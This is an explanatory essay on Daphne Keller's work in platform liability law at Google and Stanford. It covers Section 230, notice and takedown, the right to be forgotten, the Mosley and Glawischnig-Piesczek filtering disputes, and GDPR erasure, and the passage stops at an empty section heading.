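# Daphne Keller's Career in Platform Law at Google and Stanford

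## Who is Daphne Keller, and what area of law does she work in?

Daphne Keller is an American lawyer who works on the laws that make internet companies responsible for what their users say. She is Director of Platform Regulation in Stanford Law School's Program in Law, Science and Technology and a Lecturer in Law at the school, according to her faculty page, *Daphne Keller*. A platform here is an online service that gives access to content other people have made, such as a search engine, a video site, a social network or the comment section of a local newspaper.

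Keller joined Google in 2004, became Associate General Counsel and left in 2015. She moved to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, where she was Director of Intermediary Liability until 2020, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Daphne Keller*. She then directed the Program on Platform Regulation at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center before taking her current job.

Keller graduated from Brown University in 1995 with a double major in history and in modern culture and media. In *The Gatekeepers to Online Discourse*, a 2021 interview with Kolitch for the *Brown Political Review*, she said that modern culture and media had let her study how information spreads through a society, and history had shown her how people exercise power. She went on to law school because she wanted her "work and words to have as much real world impact as possible", though she admitted this might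 sound a little "head in the clouds". After Yale Law School she practiced in the litigation group at Munger, Tolles & Olson, according to Internet Policy Review's *Daphne Keller*. Her biographical notes often mention that she also attended Head Start, the federal preschool program for children from low-income families.

### Intermediary liability

Intermediary liability is the legal responsibility of companies that host, carry or link to content for what their users say or do. Platforms remove some content because of liability laws and other content by their own choice. In *Facts and Where to Find Them*, a 2020 book chapter, Keller and Paddy Leerssen treat this distinction as the starting point for any study of the subject.

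Suppose a user of a town discussion forum falsely writes that a named councillor took a bribe from a builder. The councillor writes to the forum's owner, saying the post is a lie and demanding its removal. The owner has no access to bank records and no staff to investigate, and a guilty councillor would have sent the same letter. Leaving the post up harms an innocent person's reputation, but an owner who routinely removes such posts will eventually remove a true report of corruption. The post's author is legally responsible for it but may be anonymous or have no money, so the councillor's lawyer will consider suing the forum.

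Keller (2026) used nearly the same example in *Statement of Daphne Keller*, her testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee. She told the senators that platforms cannot know whether a report of local political corruption is true and have little motivation to find out. Even a platform with all the facts may face a hard legal question, such as whether the accused is a public figure, and the answer can vary by jurisdiction.

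What a platform's owner does depends largely on the legal risk. In *Internet Platforms*, a 2018 essay for the Hoover Institution, Keller described what national laws on platform liability have in common. They typically protect a platform from claims over its users' content, often with conditions. A platform that writes the content itself, or helps a user write it, is likely to lose the protection in any country. Many countries, including China, generally don't hold a platform liable for posts it doesn't know about, because no company could catch every libel its users post. These countries differ on what a platform must do after someone complains. Some require it to act only once it knows that a court has found the content illegal, while others require it to act on an allegation alone.

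### Section 230 and the moderator's dilemma

The United States went furthest in protecting platforms because of two New York court rulings. American defamation law had long distinguished publishers from distributors. A newspaper that repeats a libel is liable as if it had written it, while a newsstand or library is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what it was distributing. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) traces how judges applied that distinction to the first online services.

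In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a columnist on a CompuServe forum had posted defamatory remarks about a competitor, who sued CompuServe. CompuServe did not review forum content before it appeared, and a federal court compared it to a newsstand and found it not liable. Prodigy, a rival service, ran screening software on its message boards and had "Board Leaders" who deleted posts that broke its guidelines. When an anonymous user attacked the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont there, the firm sued Prodigy for libel. Prodigy argued that it could not read every message, but in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) a state trial court treated it as a publisher, reasoning that its choice to police the boards amounted to editorial control.

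Together, the rulings penalized the company that had tried to moderate content, which means removing, restricting, labeling or ranking what users post. Under the Prodigy ruling, a platform that did any of this risked liability for whatever it missed. Lawyers now call this problem the moderator's dilemma. Keller told the Senate that without Section 230, most platforms would have two safe options. They could moderate so heavily that only the blandest material survived, or they could stop moderating and leave users with scams, pornography and calls to violence.

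Congress wrote Section 230 in 1996 to remove the bind and, according to the conference report on the bill, to overrule the Prodigy decision. The statute, published in the U.S. Code as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, has two main provisions. The first bars anyone from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The second protects a service that in good faith restricts material it considers objectionable, "whether or not such material is constitutionally protected". There are exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property (especially copyright), certain communications privacy laws and, since 2018, certain sex-trafficking claims. State laws apply only where they are consistent with the section.

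A 1997 case shows how much the publisher provision covers. An unidentified America Online user advertised T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and gave the home telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received threatening calls and complained to AOL, which removed the advertisement, but a similar one took its place. He sued, arguing that his complaint had put AOL on notice, as a warning would a newsstand. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred the claim, and other appeals courts have largely adopted its reasoning. In the United States, then, the councillor can sue the author of the post, but her letter does not legally oblige the forum to act.

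Keller's 2018 essay concedes that the law leaves little recourse to people like Zeran who are harmed by anonymous speech. She defends it by pointing to what happens in areas without its protection, such as copyright. The video site Vimeo employed moderators to remove obscenity and hate speech, then spent well over a decade in litigation over whether those moderators might have noticed infringing videos and left them up. Veoh, a small competitor of YouTube, faced very similar copyright claims and won on nearly identical grounds, but went bankrupt in the process, while YouTube could absorb more than $100 million in legal fees. Keller's testimony also cites a study of cases in which platforms raised Section 230. Courts relied on it as the main basis for ruling in only 42 percent of those cases, and in 28 percent they found the plaintiff's claim invalid without needing it. On this view, much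 of the law's value comes from ending weak cases early.

An appeals court has since weakened that benefit. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, ruled that Section 230 is a defense against liability and not an immunity from being sued. A trial judge can still dismiss a case under it, but a company that loses on the point can no longer appeal immediately. As a result, more than 3,000 lawsuits against Meta, TikTok and other companies can go forward. In *section 230*, a running file of posts on the news site Techdirt, Masnick and Beadon argue that the decision misreads the law's history and that early dismissal was the point of the statute. The Section 230 model is still usually called "immunity," but in that circuit it now gives companies less protection than it did.

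### Notice and takedown

Most other countries, and the United States for copyright, use a system called notice and takedown, in which a platform keeps its legal protection by removing unlawful content once someone complains about it. The American version, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, does not require platforms to monitor their users. A complainant must make certain statements under penalty of perjury, the accused user can respond with a counter-notice, and the law penalizes accusations made in bad faith.

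The EU's eCommerce Directive of 2000 was much broader, covering every kind of claim over speech, including defamation. A host that knew of unlawful content had to remove it or face liability, but governments could not impose a general duty to monitor. The European laws implementing the directive rarely prescribed a procedure, so counter-notices were uncommon. Under the directive, the councillor's letter could be enough to trigger the forum owner's duty to remove the post, and the owner would have to guess whether she was telling the truth. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms' duties, has since taken over the directive's liability rules for hosts and added its own procedures.

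Keller's central worry about such systems is over-removal, in which a platform removes lawful content to avoid legal risk or cost. A platform that gives in to a bad complaint loses one post among millions, but if it rejects a good one, it may owe damages. It also has to pay someone to judge the complaint, whether good or bad. Keller adds in her essay that a person injured by a borderline joke can decide to let it pass, while a platform that knows of the legal risk has a strong incentive to remove it.

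Researchers have tested this by sending complaints they knew to be baseless. In 2004 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom opened accounts with ten internet providers, posted a nineteenth-century political essay long out of copyright, and then complained under other names that it infringed. Seven providers took it down. Keller includes the experiment in her running list of such work, Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Empirical Evidence of Over-Removal by Internet Companies Under Intermediary Liability Laws* (2021), along with a smaller one in which Oxford researchers posted a passage from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. A British provider removed the passage without question, while an American one first asked for the sworn statements that the DMCA requires. One provider in each country is thin evidence that procedure deters false claims, and Keller calls the deterrent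 effect unmeasurable in her essay.

Larger studies count doubtful complaints. Researchers at Berkeley and Columbia reported in 2016 that 28 percent of the copyright requests they examined for Google's web search raised debatable legal claims, and that 4.2 percent targeted works the complainant did not own. Some smaller companies told them that they honored every request. Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren found that two thirds of the requests they studied against Israeli websites had nothing to do with copyright, and that most of these came from a single abusive sender. But at least 88 percent of the real copyright complaints identified clear infringement. Not every bad complaint leads to a wrongful removal, since Google rejects some of them.

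Counter-notices correct only some mistaken takedowns. In a 2019 study, Jon Penney asked 1,296 people about hypothetical takedowns, and only 34 percent said they would challenge one they thought was mistaken. By contrast, a survey published by the French culture ministry in 2020 looked at actual blocks and found that 58 percent of French internet users whose uploads had been blocked had contested the latest block, and 56 percent of the challenges succeeded.

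Keller acknowledges that most of this literature concerns copyright, because that is where the data are, and that many of the researchers had a particular interest in protecting free expression. She has asked for studies of the opposite problem, platforms failing to remove content they should. The evidence is good enough to conclude that over-removal happens regularly and that the incentives favor it, but not to estimate how often it happens with defamation complaints like the councillor's.

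### The right to be forgotten

In Europe, the councillor could also use data protection law, which does not require her to prove that anyone lied. The EU's right to be forgotten lets people have certain information about themselves removed, notably from search results for their names. She would write to the search engine instead of the forum. The post would stay online, but searches for her name would no longer return it. The search company has to weigh her privacy against the public's interest in the information, and her public office would count against her.

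Keller told the Senate that improper claims are even more common here than under copyright law. Google reports that people have asked it to remove 7.8 million web pages from its results, and that nearly half of those claims were legally invalid. That is Google's own assessment, although Keller's 2021 list mentions reports that data protection agencies often side with the company when a requester appeals. The figure suggests that many people ask for more than the law gives them, and that a company with Google's budget does refuse. It doesn't show how many of the granted requests removed something the public was entitled to find.

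### The First Amendment limit

Congress could replace Section 230 with something closer to the European model, but Keller testified that it could not use the change to rid the internet of everything people object to. The Constitution protects most hate speech and disinformation, along with much else that she calls "lawful but awful," meaning legal speech that many people find harmful or offensive. Lawmakers cannot order a platform to restrict speech that they have no power to restrict themselves, so repealing Section 230 would create no liability for such speech. She told Kolitch that liberals tend to get this wrong, while conservatives tend to believe, mistakenly, that Section 230 requires platforms to be neutral. Platforms are free to remove lawful speech under their own rules, and the statute was meant to encourage them to do so.

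Congress can impose liability for defamation, fraud and obscenity, but even there it can go too far. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books whether or not they knew the contents. Booksellers under that threat would sell only books they had inspected, and the public would lose lawful books along with the obscene ones. Keller reads the case as a warning to anyone drafting a platform law that a rule aimed only at illegal speech can still violate the First Amendment if it pushes intermediaries to suppress legal speech. American courts have seldom had to decide how much pressure is too much, because existing statutes resolve most cases first. The Congressional Research Service expects that the First Amendment alone would block some claims against platforms, but probably fewer than Section 230 does now.

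## What did she do at Google from 2004 to 2015?

Keller started at Google as a product counsel, a lawyer who works with the engineers and managers building products such as Gmail, Maps and Chrome. When a team wanted to launch a new feature, she looked for legal problems, tried to solve them, and signed off on the launch. She told Kolitch that it was a jack-of-all-trades job that forced her to learn something about laws from all over the world.

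She then became Google's lead lawyer for copyright, and later for web search. Her last post was Associate General Counsel, with the title Director of Intermediary Liability and Free Expression, which she says she made up. She recalled that in 2012 people thought of this as "a niche, weird topic." She also said that everyone she worked with in the early years cared about users' privacy and free expression, but that this changed somewhat as the company grew and hired people who were less interested in these issues.

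Her biography at Stanford's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society lists five court cases from these years. Two were American copyright suits, one by the media company Viacom over clips on YouTube and one by Perfect 10, a publisher of nude photographs, over Google's image search. In Equustek, a Canadian manufacturer wanted Google to remove a rival's websites from its search results worldwide. Metropolitan Schools was an English libel claim over search results, and Mosley was a dispute over private photographs. It is unclear how much of each case she handled herself. Most of her work concerned law and policy outside the United States, according to *New Director for CIS Intermediary Liability Project*, Stanford Law School's announcement of her next job. By then she had also taught internet law as a lecturer at UC Berkeley's law school and taught courses at Berkeley's School of Information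 and Duke's law school.

### The Turkish politician's complaint

Very early in her time at Google, Keller encountered a real complaint like the councillor's letter. A Turkish politician said that a news report accusing him of self-dealing was untrue, defamatory and illegal. Google might have been helping people find a lie about him, or the report could have been important journalism that people in Turkey needed about their elected officials. "We just could not validate or invalidate the claim," she told Kolitch, adding that there were many cases like it. She did not say whether Google removed the report from its results.

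Her preferred solution was to have a judge decide. She explained this in January 2012 to the Leveson Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the practices and ethics of the press that followed the phone-hacking scandal at the *News of the World*. She came from the United States to testify under oath, alongside David John Collins, a Google vice-president for communications. The transcript, the Leveson Inquiry's *Morning Hearing on 26 January 2012* (2012), contains her fullest public account of how Google handled complaints about search results.

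A website's operator can delete a page or mark it as off limits to search engines, and Google then drops it from the results. Keller thought this by far the best outcome for a victim of defamation, since the content itself disappears. If the operator does not respond, the victim can fill in a form on Google's site, giving each page's web address and the legal objection to it. Keller's team in California reviewed these complaints and applied UK law to the UK service, with help from outside lawyers.

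Some complainants sent a court order they had won against the author or publisher. These orders did not bind Google, but its policy was to honor them because a judge had already looked at the facts and weighed any public interest defense. Without an order, her team had to decide for itself. She estimated that either kind of complaint took days.

Lord Justice Leveson, who chaired the inquiry, asked whether Google could look for copies of a story on behalf of people who could prove their case but could not find every copy themselves. Keller answered that people did ask for this, but that Google was not in a good position to examine every web address and work out which ones broke the law.

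Keller had more difficulty defending Google's practice of removing pages country by country. When Google removed a page under UK law, it removed it from google.co.uk, and a British user could still find it on google.com. Keller argued that if Google applied every country's law to every version of its service, British users would see results filtered for the laws of Japan, Chile and France, a "lowest common denominator of lawful speech." Barr, a lawyer for the inquiry, pointed out that her system had the opposite effect, because anyone willing to look in the right country could find the material, and she replied, "I suppose you could put it that way."

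### Max Mosley's demand for a filter

Barr's example was Max Mosley, the former head of motor racing's governing body. In 2008 the *News of the World* published a story, with photographs and covertly filmed video, about Mosley taking part in what it called a Nazi-themed orgy. Mosley sued, and the High Court found the Nazi allegation unproven, ruled that the paper had violated his privacy, and awarded him £60,000. By then people had copied the pictures to websites around the world. Mosley said he had spent at least £500,000 in 23 countries trying to get rid of them, according to a Guardian report that Dawn reprinted.

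Google removed links to the hundreds of pages Mosley reported, but he wanted it to recognize the pictures and block them wherever they appeared. In December 2011, he told Parliament's Joint Committee on Privacy and Injunctions, a group of MPs and peers, that Google had no excuse for showing the pictures again because a court had already ruled on them and he could supply copies. He was pursuing the search engine as well as the websites because a picture on an obscure site that no search engine finds "is just village gossip," he said in testimony reported by the BBC's *Max Mosley urges privacy action over web search results*. He maintained that blocking was technically feasible and that Google had refused to do it as "a matter of principle."

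Keller appeared before the same committee on January 30, 2012, four days after the Leveson hearing, along with Collins and witnesses from Facebook and Twitter (UK Parliament, *Committee questions social media groups, Phil Hall and Max Clifford*, 2012). Lord Mawhinney, a Conservative peer, asked whether technology or company policy stood in Mosley's way. Her answer pointed to both. She said Google had no mechanism for finding and removing duplicate pictures or text. Someone could develop one, but she thought it a bad idea because software, unlike a judge, could not see the context in which a picture or phrase appeared. Ben Bradshaw, a former culture secretary, called her answers "totally unconvincing" and told her, "You could do it if you want to, you choose not to" (Out-Law, *Google 'chooses' not to censor Mosley content, MP says*).

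She had made the argument at greater length to Leveson. The same image or phrase might appear in news reporting, scholarship or art criticism, and a filter would remove those pages too, so a small newspaper could lose the readers it gets from search. Barr suggested blocking combinations of search words instead, so that "Max Mosley Formula 1" would work and more pointed searches would not. She thought this was even riskier. The court in the Metropolitan Schools case had considered a similar request to block a pair of words and found that it would have blocked a number of innocent sites. She also said that her mobile carrier had refused the night before to show her photographs of her children that her husband had put on Flickr. The carrier had asked her to confirm that she was over 18, then told her she was not allowed to confirm it.

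The story about the children illustrates clumsy filtering well, but the carrier was running an age check, which has little in common with matching a known photograph. Her point about context is also stronger for words than for pictures. A filter that looked for particular photographs would catch a news report only if the report reproduced one of them. Mosley also had a judgment from a court that had heard the facts, which is what Keller said she wanted from complainants. She answered that Google could not know what legal defense each of the other websites might have. That is true, although it is hard to think of many good defenses for republishing these pictures.

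Keller also told the committee that forcing search engines to monitor proactively might not be consistent with the EU's eCommerce Directive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Legislation to enforce Google filtering proposed*. The EU's Court of Justice had recently applied the directive's ban on general monitoring in *Scarlet v SABAM*, a case about filtering for copyright infringement. She acknowledged that Google did more than wait for individual complaints in one category, child sexual abuse material. Even there, she had told Leveson, it relied on lists of web addresses from bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation.

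The Joint Committee on Privacy and Injunctions (2012) published its report on March 27 and sided with Mosley. Using Bradshaw's phrase, it called Google's objections in principle to developing the technology "totally unconvincing." It said that search engines should build and use such tools, and that Parliament should legislate if necessary to make them do so. Its main reason, quoted in Out-Law's *Search engines should face legal requirement to censor privacy-invasive material*, was that a person with a clear court order should not have to go back to court repeatedly over the same material. Keller's evidence suggests that this slightly misdescribed the problem. Mosley could report a new page to Google free of charge and without a fresh order, but he had to find each one first, with no prospect of ever finishing.

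The dispute moved to France, where Mosley had sued. In September 2013 Keller signed a post on Google's European blog, Google (2013), accusing him of asking for "an alarming new model of automated censorship." She wrote that a filter might block news reports about his own lawsuit, and that any start-up could face the same expensive obligation to build one. She also argued that a filter would not work, because the pages would remain online and people would find them in other ways. One blog Mosley had complained about got the vast majority of its visits from outside web search. That is a single example, and if search did so little to help people find the pictures, removing them from search results would also do the public little harm.

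On November 6 the Paris court ruled for Mosley. It ordered Google to keep nine images of him out of its image search results for five years and gave it two months to comply, according to WILMap, Stanford's online guide to intermediary liability law worldwide. The court also awarded him one euro in damages. In a statement printed in Index on Censorship's *French court orders Google to filter Mosley photos*, Keller called the ruling "troubling" and said Google's existing removal process was an effective way of helping him. Slate's *Netizen Report* (2013) reported that Google planned to appeal.

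### The Google Spain ruling

Six months later, Google lost a much bigger case. In March 2010, Mario Costeja González had complained to Spain's data protection agency that a Google search for his name led to two pages of the newspaper *La Vanguardia* from early 1998. The pages carried notices of a property auction to recover social security debts he owed. The proceedings had ended years earlier, and he said any reference to them was now irrelevant. He wanted the newspaper to remove or alter the pages and Google to stop linking to them.

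The agency rejected the complaint against the newspaper, which had published the notices lawfully. The labor ministry had ordered their publication to attract as many bidders as possible. But the agency upheld the complaint against Google. Google challenged that decision in Spain's National High Court, which referred the questions of EU law to the Court of Justice.

In *Google Spain SL v. Agencia Espanola de Proteccion de Datos* (2014), Google made two main arguments to the Court of Justice of the European Union. It said that a search engine does not "process" personal data on other people's pages, since it handles all information alike without picking out what is personal. It also said that even if it did, Google could not be the "controller," the party that data protection law makes responsible, because it had no knowledge of the data and no control over them. The court rejected both arguments.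 It held that collecting, indexing, storing and displaying information are all forms of processing under the EU's 1995 data protection directive, and that Google decided why and how its search engine did these things. The court also held that European law applied even though an American company ran the search engine, because Google had a Spanish subsidiary that sold the advertising that made the service profitable.

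The judges focused on what happens when someone searches for a person's name. The results bring together scattered facts that would otherwise be very hard to connect, letting a stranger build a profile of that person. The judges regarded this as an intrusion separate from the original publication and potentially more serious. Google could therefore have a duty to remove a link even though the newspaper had a right to keep the page.

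The duty covers the results of a search for the person's name. In its press release, *An internet search engine operator is responsible for the processing* (2014), the Court explained that a search company must remove links if the information is inadequate, irrelevant, no longer relevant or excessive, given the time that has passed, even if the information is true and its publication lawful. As a general rule, the person's rights outweigh both the company's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page, but the public's interest can prevail for particular reasons, such as the person's role in public life.

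Under the Court's ruling, a person applies directly to the search company, which must examine the merits of the request and make the first decision. If it refuses, the person can go to the data protection authority or a court, either of which can order the company to remove the link. Keller had recommended a very different process to Leveson, in which the publisher could defend the story and someone would collect facts and apply a public interest defense. The Court did not ask Google to search for copies, as Mosley had, but it gave the company the kind of judgment Keller had said she would rather leave to judges. It stated a route of appeal only for applicants whose requests were refused.

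Little is documented about her own part in Google's response. Stanford Law School lists the "evolving" right to be forgotten among the issues she worked on but doesn't attribute any particular decision to her. Other people presented the company's position in public. Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, wrote about the first requests in the summer of 2014. William Malcolm, in a talk at Cambridge titled *The Changing Landscape for Search Engines After Google Spain*, described the practical work of applying a ruling that Google "didn't exactly welcome" but respected. Keller's detailed criticism came later, at Stanford, after the EU had replaced the 1995 directive with the GDPR.

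By 2026, Keller could cite Google's count, in which nearly half of the claims were invalid. She used it to argue to the Senate that people misuse any system in which a complaint can make information disappear. Defenders of the right to be forgotten would emphasize that more than half of the claims were valid by the same count. Many of the people who made those valid claims would have had no case against the publisher. Drummond himself found it hard not to sympathize with some of the early requests. eWeek's *Google Working Out Specifics of EU's 'Right to Forget' Law* quotes his examples of a man whom police had questioned about a crime but never charged, and a mother who wanted articles naming her daughter, an abuse victim, removed from the results.

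The digital rights group Access Now argued that the right to be forgotten is not automatic, and that Google already regularly removed links from all searches, not just searches for a name, over alleged copyright infringement. The group went too far in saying that results about public figures should stay as they are. The Court said that a person's public role can outweigh privacy, so the search company has to decide whether it does for each request.

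## What did she work on at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society from 2015 to 2020?

In September 2015 Keller became director of intermediary liability at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, where she worked on the same laws as in her previous job. She led a two-year-old project on how liability laws around the world affect free expression and innovation. According to Stanford Law School, her duties were policy analysis, advocacy, and managing and developing the center's work on the subject.

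She started with the dispute over the right to be forgotten. In her final months at Google, she had traveled with the company's advisory council on it and listened to many of Europe's leading thinkers on data protection. She came to believe that data protection specialists and intermediary liability specialists had trouble even understanding each other's concerns.

### Erasure requests under the GDPR

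The EU was then replacing the directive behind the Google Spain ruling with the GDPR. Keller wrote a series of posts about the draft for the journal Internet Policy Review, beginning in October 2015 with *Intermediary Liability and User Content under Europe's New Data Protection Law*. She made the full argument in *The Right Tools* (2017), which the Berkeley Technology Law Journal published in final form in 2018. Her complaint was about procedure, because she expected platforms to delete more than a law required unless the process was well designed. She took no position on whether people should be able to erase truthful information about themselves.

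Suppose the councillor from the town forum asks the owner to erase the bribery post as inaccurate personal data, instead of claiming defamation. The GDPR lets her demand that the owner "restrict" the data while checking their accuracy, which for a public post means taking it offline before anyone has judged her complaint. The owner then decides whether to erase it permanently. The regulation makes an exception for free expression, but the owner has to decide whether it applies, knowing that the maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Keller thought that well-advised companies would expect much smaller fines, but that most companies would not have such advice.

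The person who wrote the post may never be told that it was removed. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to notify users whose content they remove and to let them appeal. But as Keller (2026) explains in *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech*, data protection authorities and courts have said that the GDPR generally prohibits such notices, at least for search results. Applying that rule to the town forum would shut the writer out of the dispute, though no one else might have evidence of the bribe.

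From 2016, Google removed 44.7 percent of the pages that private individuals complained about, but only 11.7 percent of those that politicians and government officials complained about. These figures predate the GDPR's start in 2018 and are little evidence of what a small forum would do.

Keller wanted to keep the right to erasure but change the procedure for handling requests. Europe already had rules under the eCommerce Directive for complaints about other people's posts, and in *Solving data protection problems with eCommerce Directive tools* (2015) she proposed a clause applying those rules to erasure requests. In her later article, she added that only search engines, not hosts such as Twitter, should have to handle these requests, and that regulators should not fine a company for refusing one in good faith. The obvious weakness of her proposal is that the directive itself prescribed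 little procedure. Keller conceded that over-removal was widespread under the existing laws, but she thought them "worlds better" than the GDPR's provisions.

Data protection authorities saw less need to involve publishers. In 2016 Spain's regulator fined Google €150,000 for telling a publisher that it had removed one of the publisher's pages from search results. The regulator reasoned that the publisher had no legal interest in being told, because search engines don't recognize any right of publishers to appear in their results.

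The EU's Court of Justice gave a stronger reply in December 2025. Someone had posted an ad on Publi24, a Romanian classified-ads site, that appeared to offer a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. She complained, and the site removed it within an hour, but other sites had already copied it. Notice and takedown had worked about as well as it can but had not protected her. In its *Russmedia* ruling, the Court held that the site was a "controller" of her data and could not rely on the directive's immunity. The Court said the site should have screened ads for sensitive personal data before publishing them, checked who was placing them, and taken measures against copying.

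The Court rejected the core of Keller's proposed fix, at least for sites like Publi24. She objects that its reasons for calling Publi24 a controller, such as the way the site organized its ads, would apply to a great many platforms. Sensitive data under the GDPR include political opinions, so a duty to screen for such data could cover a lot of ordinary argument about politicians. She also points out that the company did not manage to file a brief with the Court. But her preferred system starts with a complaint, and she has no good answer for a victim when the harm is already done by then.

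### States, platforms and *Zhang v. Baidu*

Keller thought the Spanish regulator's reasoning hid the government's part in the removal. The law had required Google to act, yet the publisher could not object because Google would have been free to drop the page anyway. She generalized this argument in *Who Do You Sue?* (2019), an essay for the Hoover Institution. Constitutions and human rights law limit governments' power to suppress lawful speech, but they mostly leave private companies free to remove it. A government can therefore get a company to remove speech that the government could not lawfully order removed.

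Governments sometimes get platforms to suppress speech through liability laws that make removal the safe choice, and sometimes through jawboning, which is informal pressure by officials on a private company. Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Microsoft agreed with the European Commission to ban hate speech in their own rules. When one of them deletes a post under those rules, it is formally enforcing a contract with its user, who has no clear way to argue that European law protects the post. The same companies built a shared database of digital fingerprints for terrorist images and videos, which a dozen platforms were using by January 2018. Keller says that similar tools are widely believed to have caused YouTube's deletion of more than 100,000 videos documenting abuses in Syria. The Syrian Archive, which had collected the videos for use in prosecutions, could do little except ask YouTube to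 reconsider.

American courts occasionally stop officials from pressuring companies this way. Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, pressed credit card companies to cut off the classified-ads site Backpage after a court had told him he had no authority to close it. A federal appeals court ruled that he had violated the First Amendment, but by then Backpage had lost its payment services.

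*Zhang v. Baidu* shows how speakers can be left with no one they can successfully sue. New York residents who wrote in support of democracy in China accused Baidu, the dominant Chinese search engine, of suppressing their work at the Chinese government's behest. They asked a federal court in New York to make Baidu restore it. They could sue only the company, because no American official had done anything to them and the First Amendment does not bind the Chinese government. But the court held that the First Amendment protected Baidu, because an order to restore the material would interfere with its right to decide what to show. If Congress had imposed the same restriction, the activists could have challenged it as unconstitutional. Keller called the case "a stark example" when she described it to Kolitch.

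The case is also awkward for her because she opposes the most direct remedy, a must-carry rule, which would legally require a platform to keep up content it would prefer to remove. Such a rule would have given the activists a claim. Keller argues that such claims fail under American law. More than two dozen plaintiffs had tried by 2019, and all had lost. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the Supreme Court protected a speaker distributing religious literature in a company-owned town, but later decisions limited the rule to companies that run an entire town. California can require shopping malls to admit people handing out leaflets, but Keller doubts that this would extend to platforms, which have speech rights of their own.

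She also thinks the results would be bad. A platform required to carry everything legal would have to carry rape threats worded to stay just inside the law, which would drive away some of the women receiving them, as well as advertisers. A milder rule, letting platforms remove only highly offensive material, would make the government decide which lawful speech was offensive enough to remove.

Those are good reasons not to require platforms to carry everything, but they are less persuasive against an order to restore one particular post. Appeals courts in Brazil had made YouTube restore parody videos and compensate their creator, and some German judges had ordered Facebook to reinstate posts. In a later adaptation of the essay for Techdirt, Keller added Poland and Italy to the countries where such claims had succeeded. She attributes these rulings partly to legal traditions in which people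 can assert fundamental rights against private companies. The foreign cases suggest that a narrow duty to restore posts is workable, but they don't show that an American court could impose one.

Keller herself proposed that courts recognize the state's role in removals and that laws expose it, for example by requiring disclosure of what platforms delete at the request of police units. These proposals might help the Syrian Archive, but not the plaintiffs in *Zhang*, who knew which state was involved. Keller acknowledges that Congress may have no constitutional power to stop platforms from enforcing foreign speech rules.

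### Court-ordered filters

While Max Mosley had wanted Google to recognize copies of photographs, Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, then leader of Austria's Green Party, wanted Facebook to recognize words. A user had shared a news article about her party's refugee policy and called her a "lousy traitor," a "corrupt oaf" and a member of a "fascist party." Austrian courts found this defamatory and ordered Facebook to keep such content from reappearing. Austria's Supreme Court then asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the order broke the eCommerce Directive's ban on general monitoring.

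In October 2019 the Court ruled that a national court may order a platform to remove posts that are identical or "equivalent" to one the national court has found illegal, whoever posts them, and that the directive does not stop it from making the order worldwide. "Equivalent" posts convey essentially the same message in slightly different words. The order must be precise enough that the platform can use automated tools and need not make an "independent assessment" of each post. Keller (2019) noted in *The CJEU's new filtering case, the Terrorist Content Regulation* that earlier rulings had treated monitoring of every customer as general. The Court now considered monitoring specific if a judge had specified what to look for, even if software had to scan everything on Facebook to find it.

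Her main objection was that software cannot recognize context, as she had also argued against Mosley's filter. In *Filtering Facebook* (2019), she wrote that a filter for "fascist party" would catch friends teasing each other, serious political debate and news reports about the lawsuit. One Austrian court had described a narrower filter that would block the insults only when they appeared with a picture of the politician. That filter would make fewer mistakes, but Facebook would have to run facial recognition on its users' photographs, including pictures of people who had never joined.

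Human reviewers could catch some of the filter's mistakes. But if a court cannot require an independent assessment, it apparently cannot require Facebook to have employees check its decisions, although Facebook may do so voluntarily. This problem is central to Keller's critique in *Facebook Filters, Fundamental Rights, and the CJEU's Glawischnig-Piesczek Ruling* (2020), where she concluded that judges would struggle to write an order that satisfied both the directive and users' fundamental rights. The users whose posts were at risk had not been heard, because only the politician and Facebook were parties and no civil society group had intervened.

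Keller calculated that a filter with a 0.1 percent error rate would make 720,000 mistakes a day on Facebook, which received half a million comments a minute. Her arithmetic is right, but she assumed that the error rate applies to every comment. A filter looking for insults to one Austrian politician would flag far fewer comments.

Von Danwitz (2020), in *The Contribution of EU Law to the Regulation of Online Speech*, responds directly to Keller. He argues that a defamed person needs protection from the message, and that having to report each copy would leave that person chasing new copies as old ones came down. He considers content "identical" only if it does the same legal harm, so the order doesn't cover a joke or news report that repeats the phrase. He says a post is not "equivalent" if the platform has any doubt, so it can stay up. He adds that most of what critics wanted the Court to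 settle, including the limits of free speech, was for the national courts to decide.

This is a sensible account of what the law should protect, but it doesn't explain how a filter would apply it. A program that matches phrases can't tell which cases are doubtful. To leave the news report up, a person or program has to recognize it as a news report, which is the kind of judgment the Court said an order must not require. The Austrian Supreme Court ruled for Glawischnig-Piesczek in September 2020, a few months after Keller's article appeared.

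The EU court has since moved closer to Keller's position on copyright. It upheld a law that in effect requires large platforms to filter uploads, but only if national authorities interpret the law so that filters do not block lawful uploads. Digital Freedom Fund's *CJEU says upload filters must respect user rights* calls this "easier said than done," given the record of the filters already in use.

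The technology has changed more than the law. The filters in common use in 2019 mostly found copies of known images, audio and video, and Keller knew of no major platform that automatically blocked posts based on their text. In 2017 tests, commercial text filters were 70 to 80 percent accurate and had particular trouble with jokes and sarcasm. In 2020 she said in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Daphne Keller of the Program on Platform Regulation* that AI tools "can't really 'understand' what we are saying."

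Large language models have made that description out of date for most practical purposes. They can process a post together with the article it shares, and usually distinguish an insult from a report quoting it. Her examples of banter and news coverage are therefore weaker evidence against filters now. A model still cannot determine from a post whether a councillor took a bribe. It is unclear whether a European court could order Facebook to use such a model, since a program that weighs context is arguably making the independent assessment that the Court ruled out.

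### What the evidence could show

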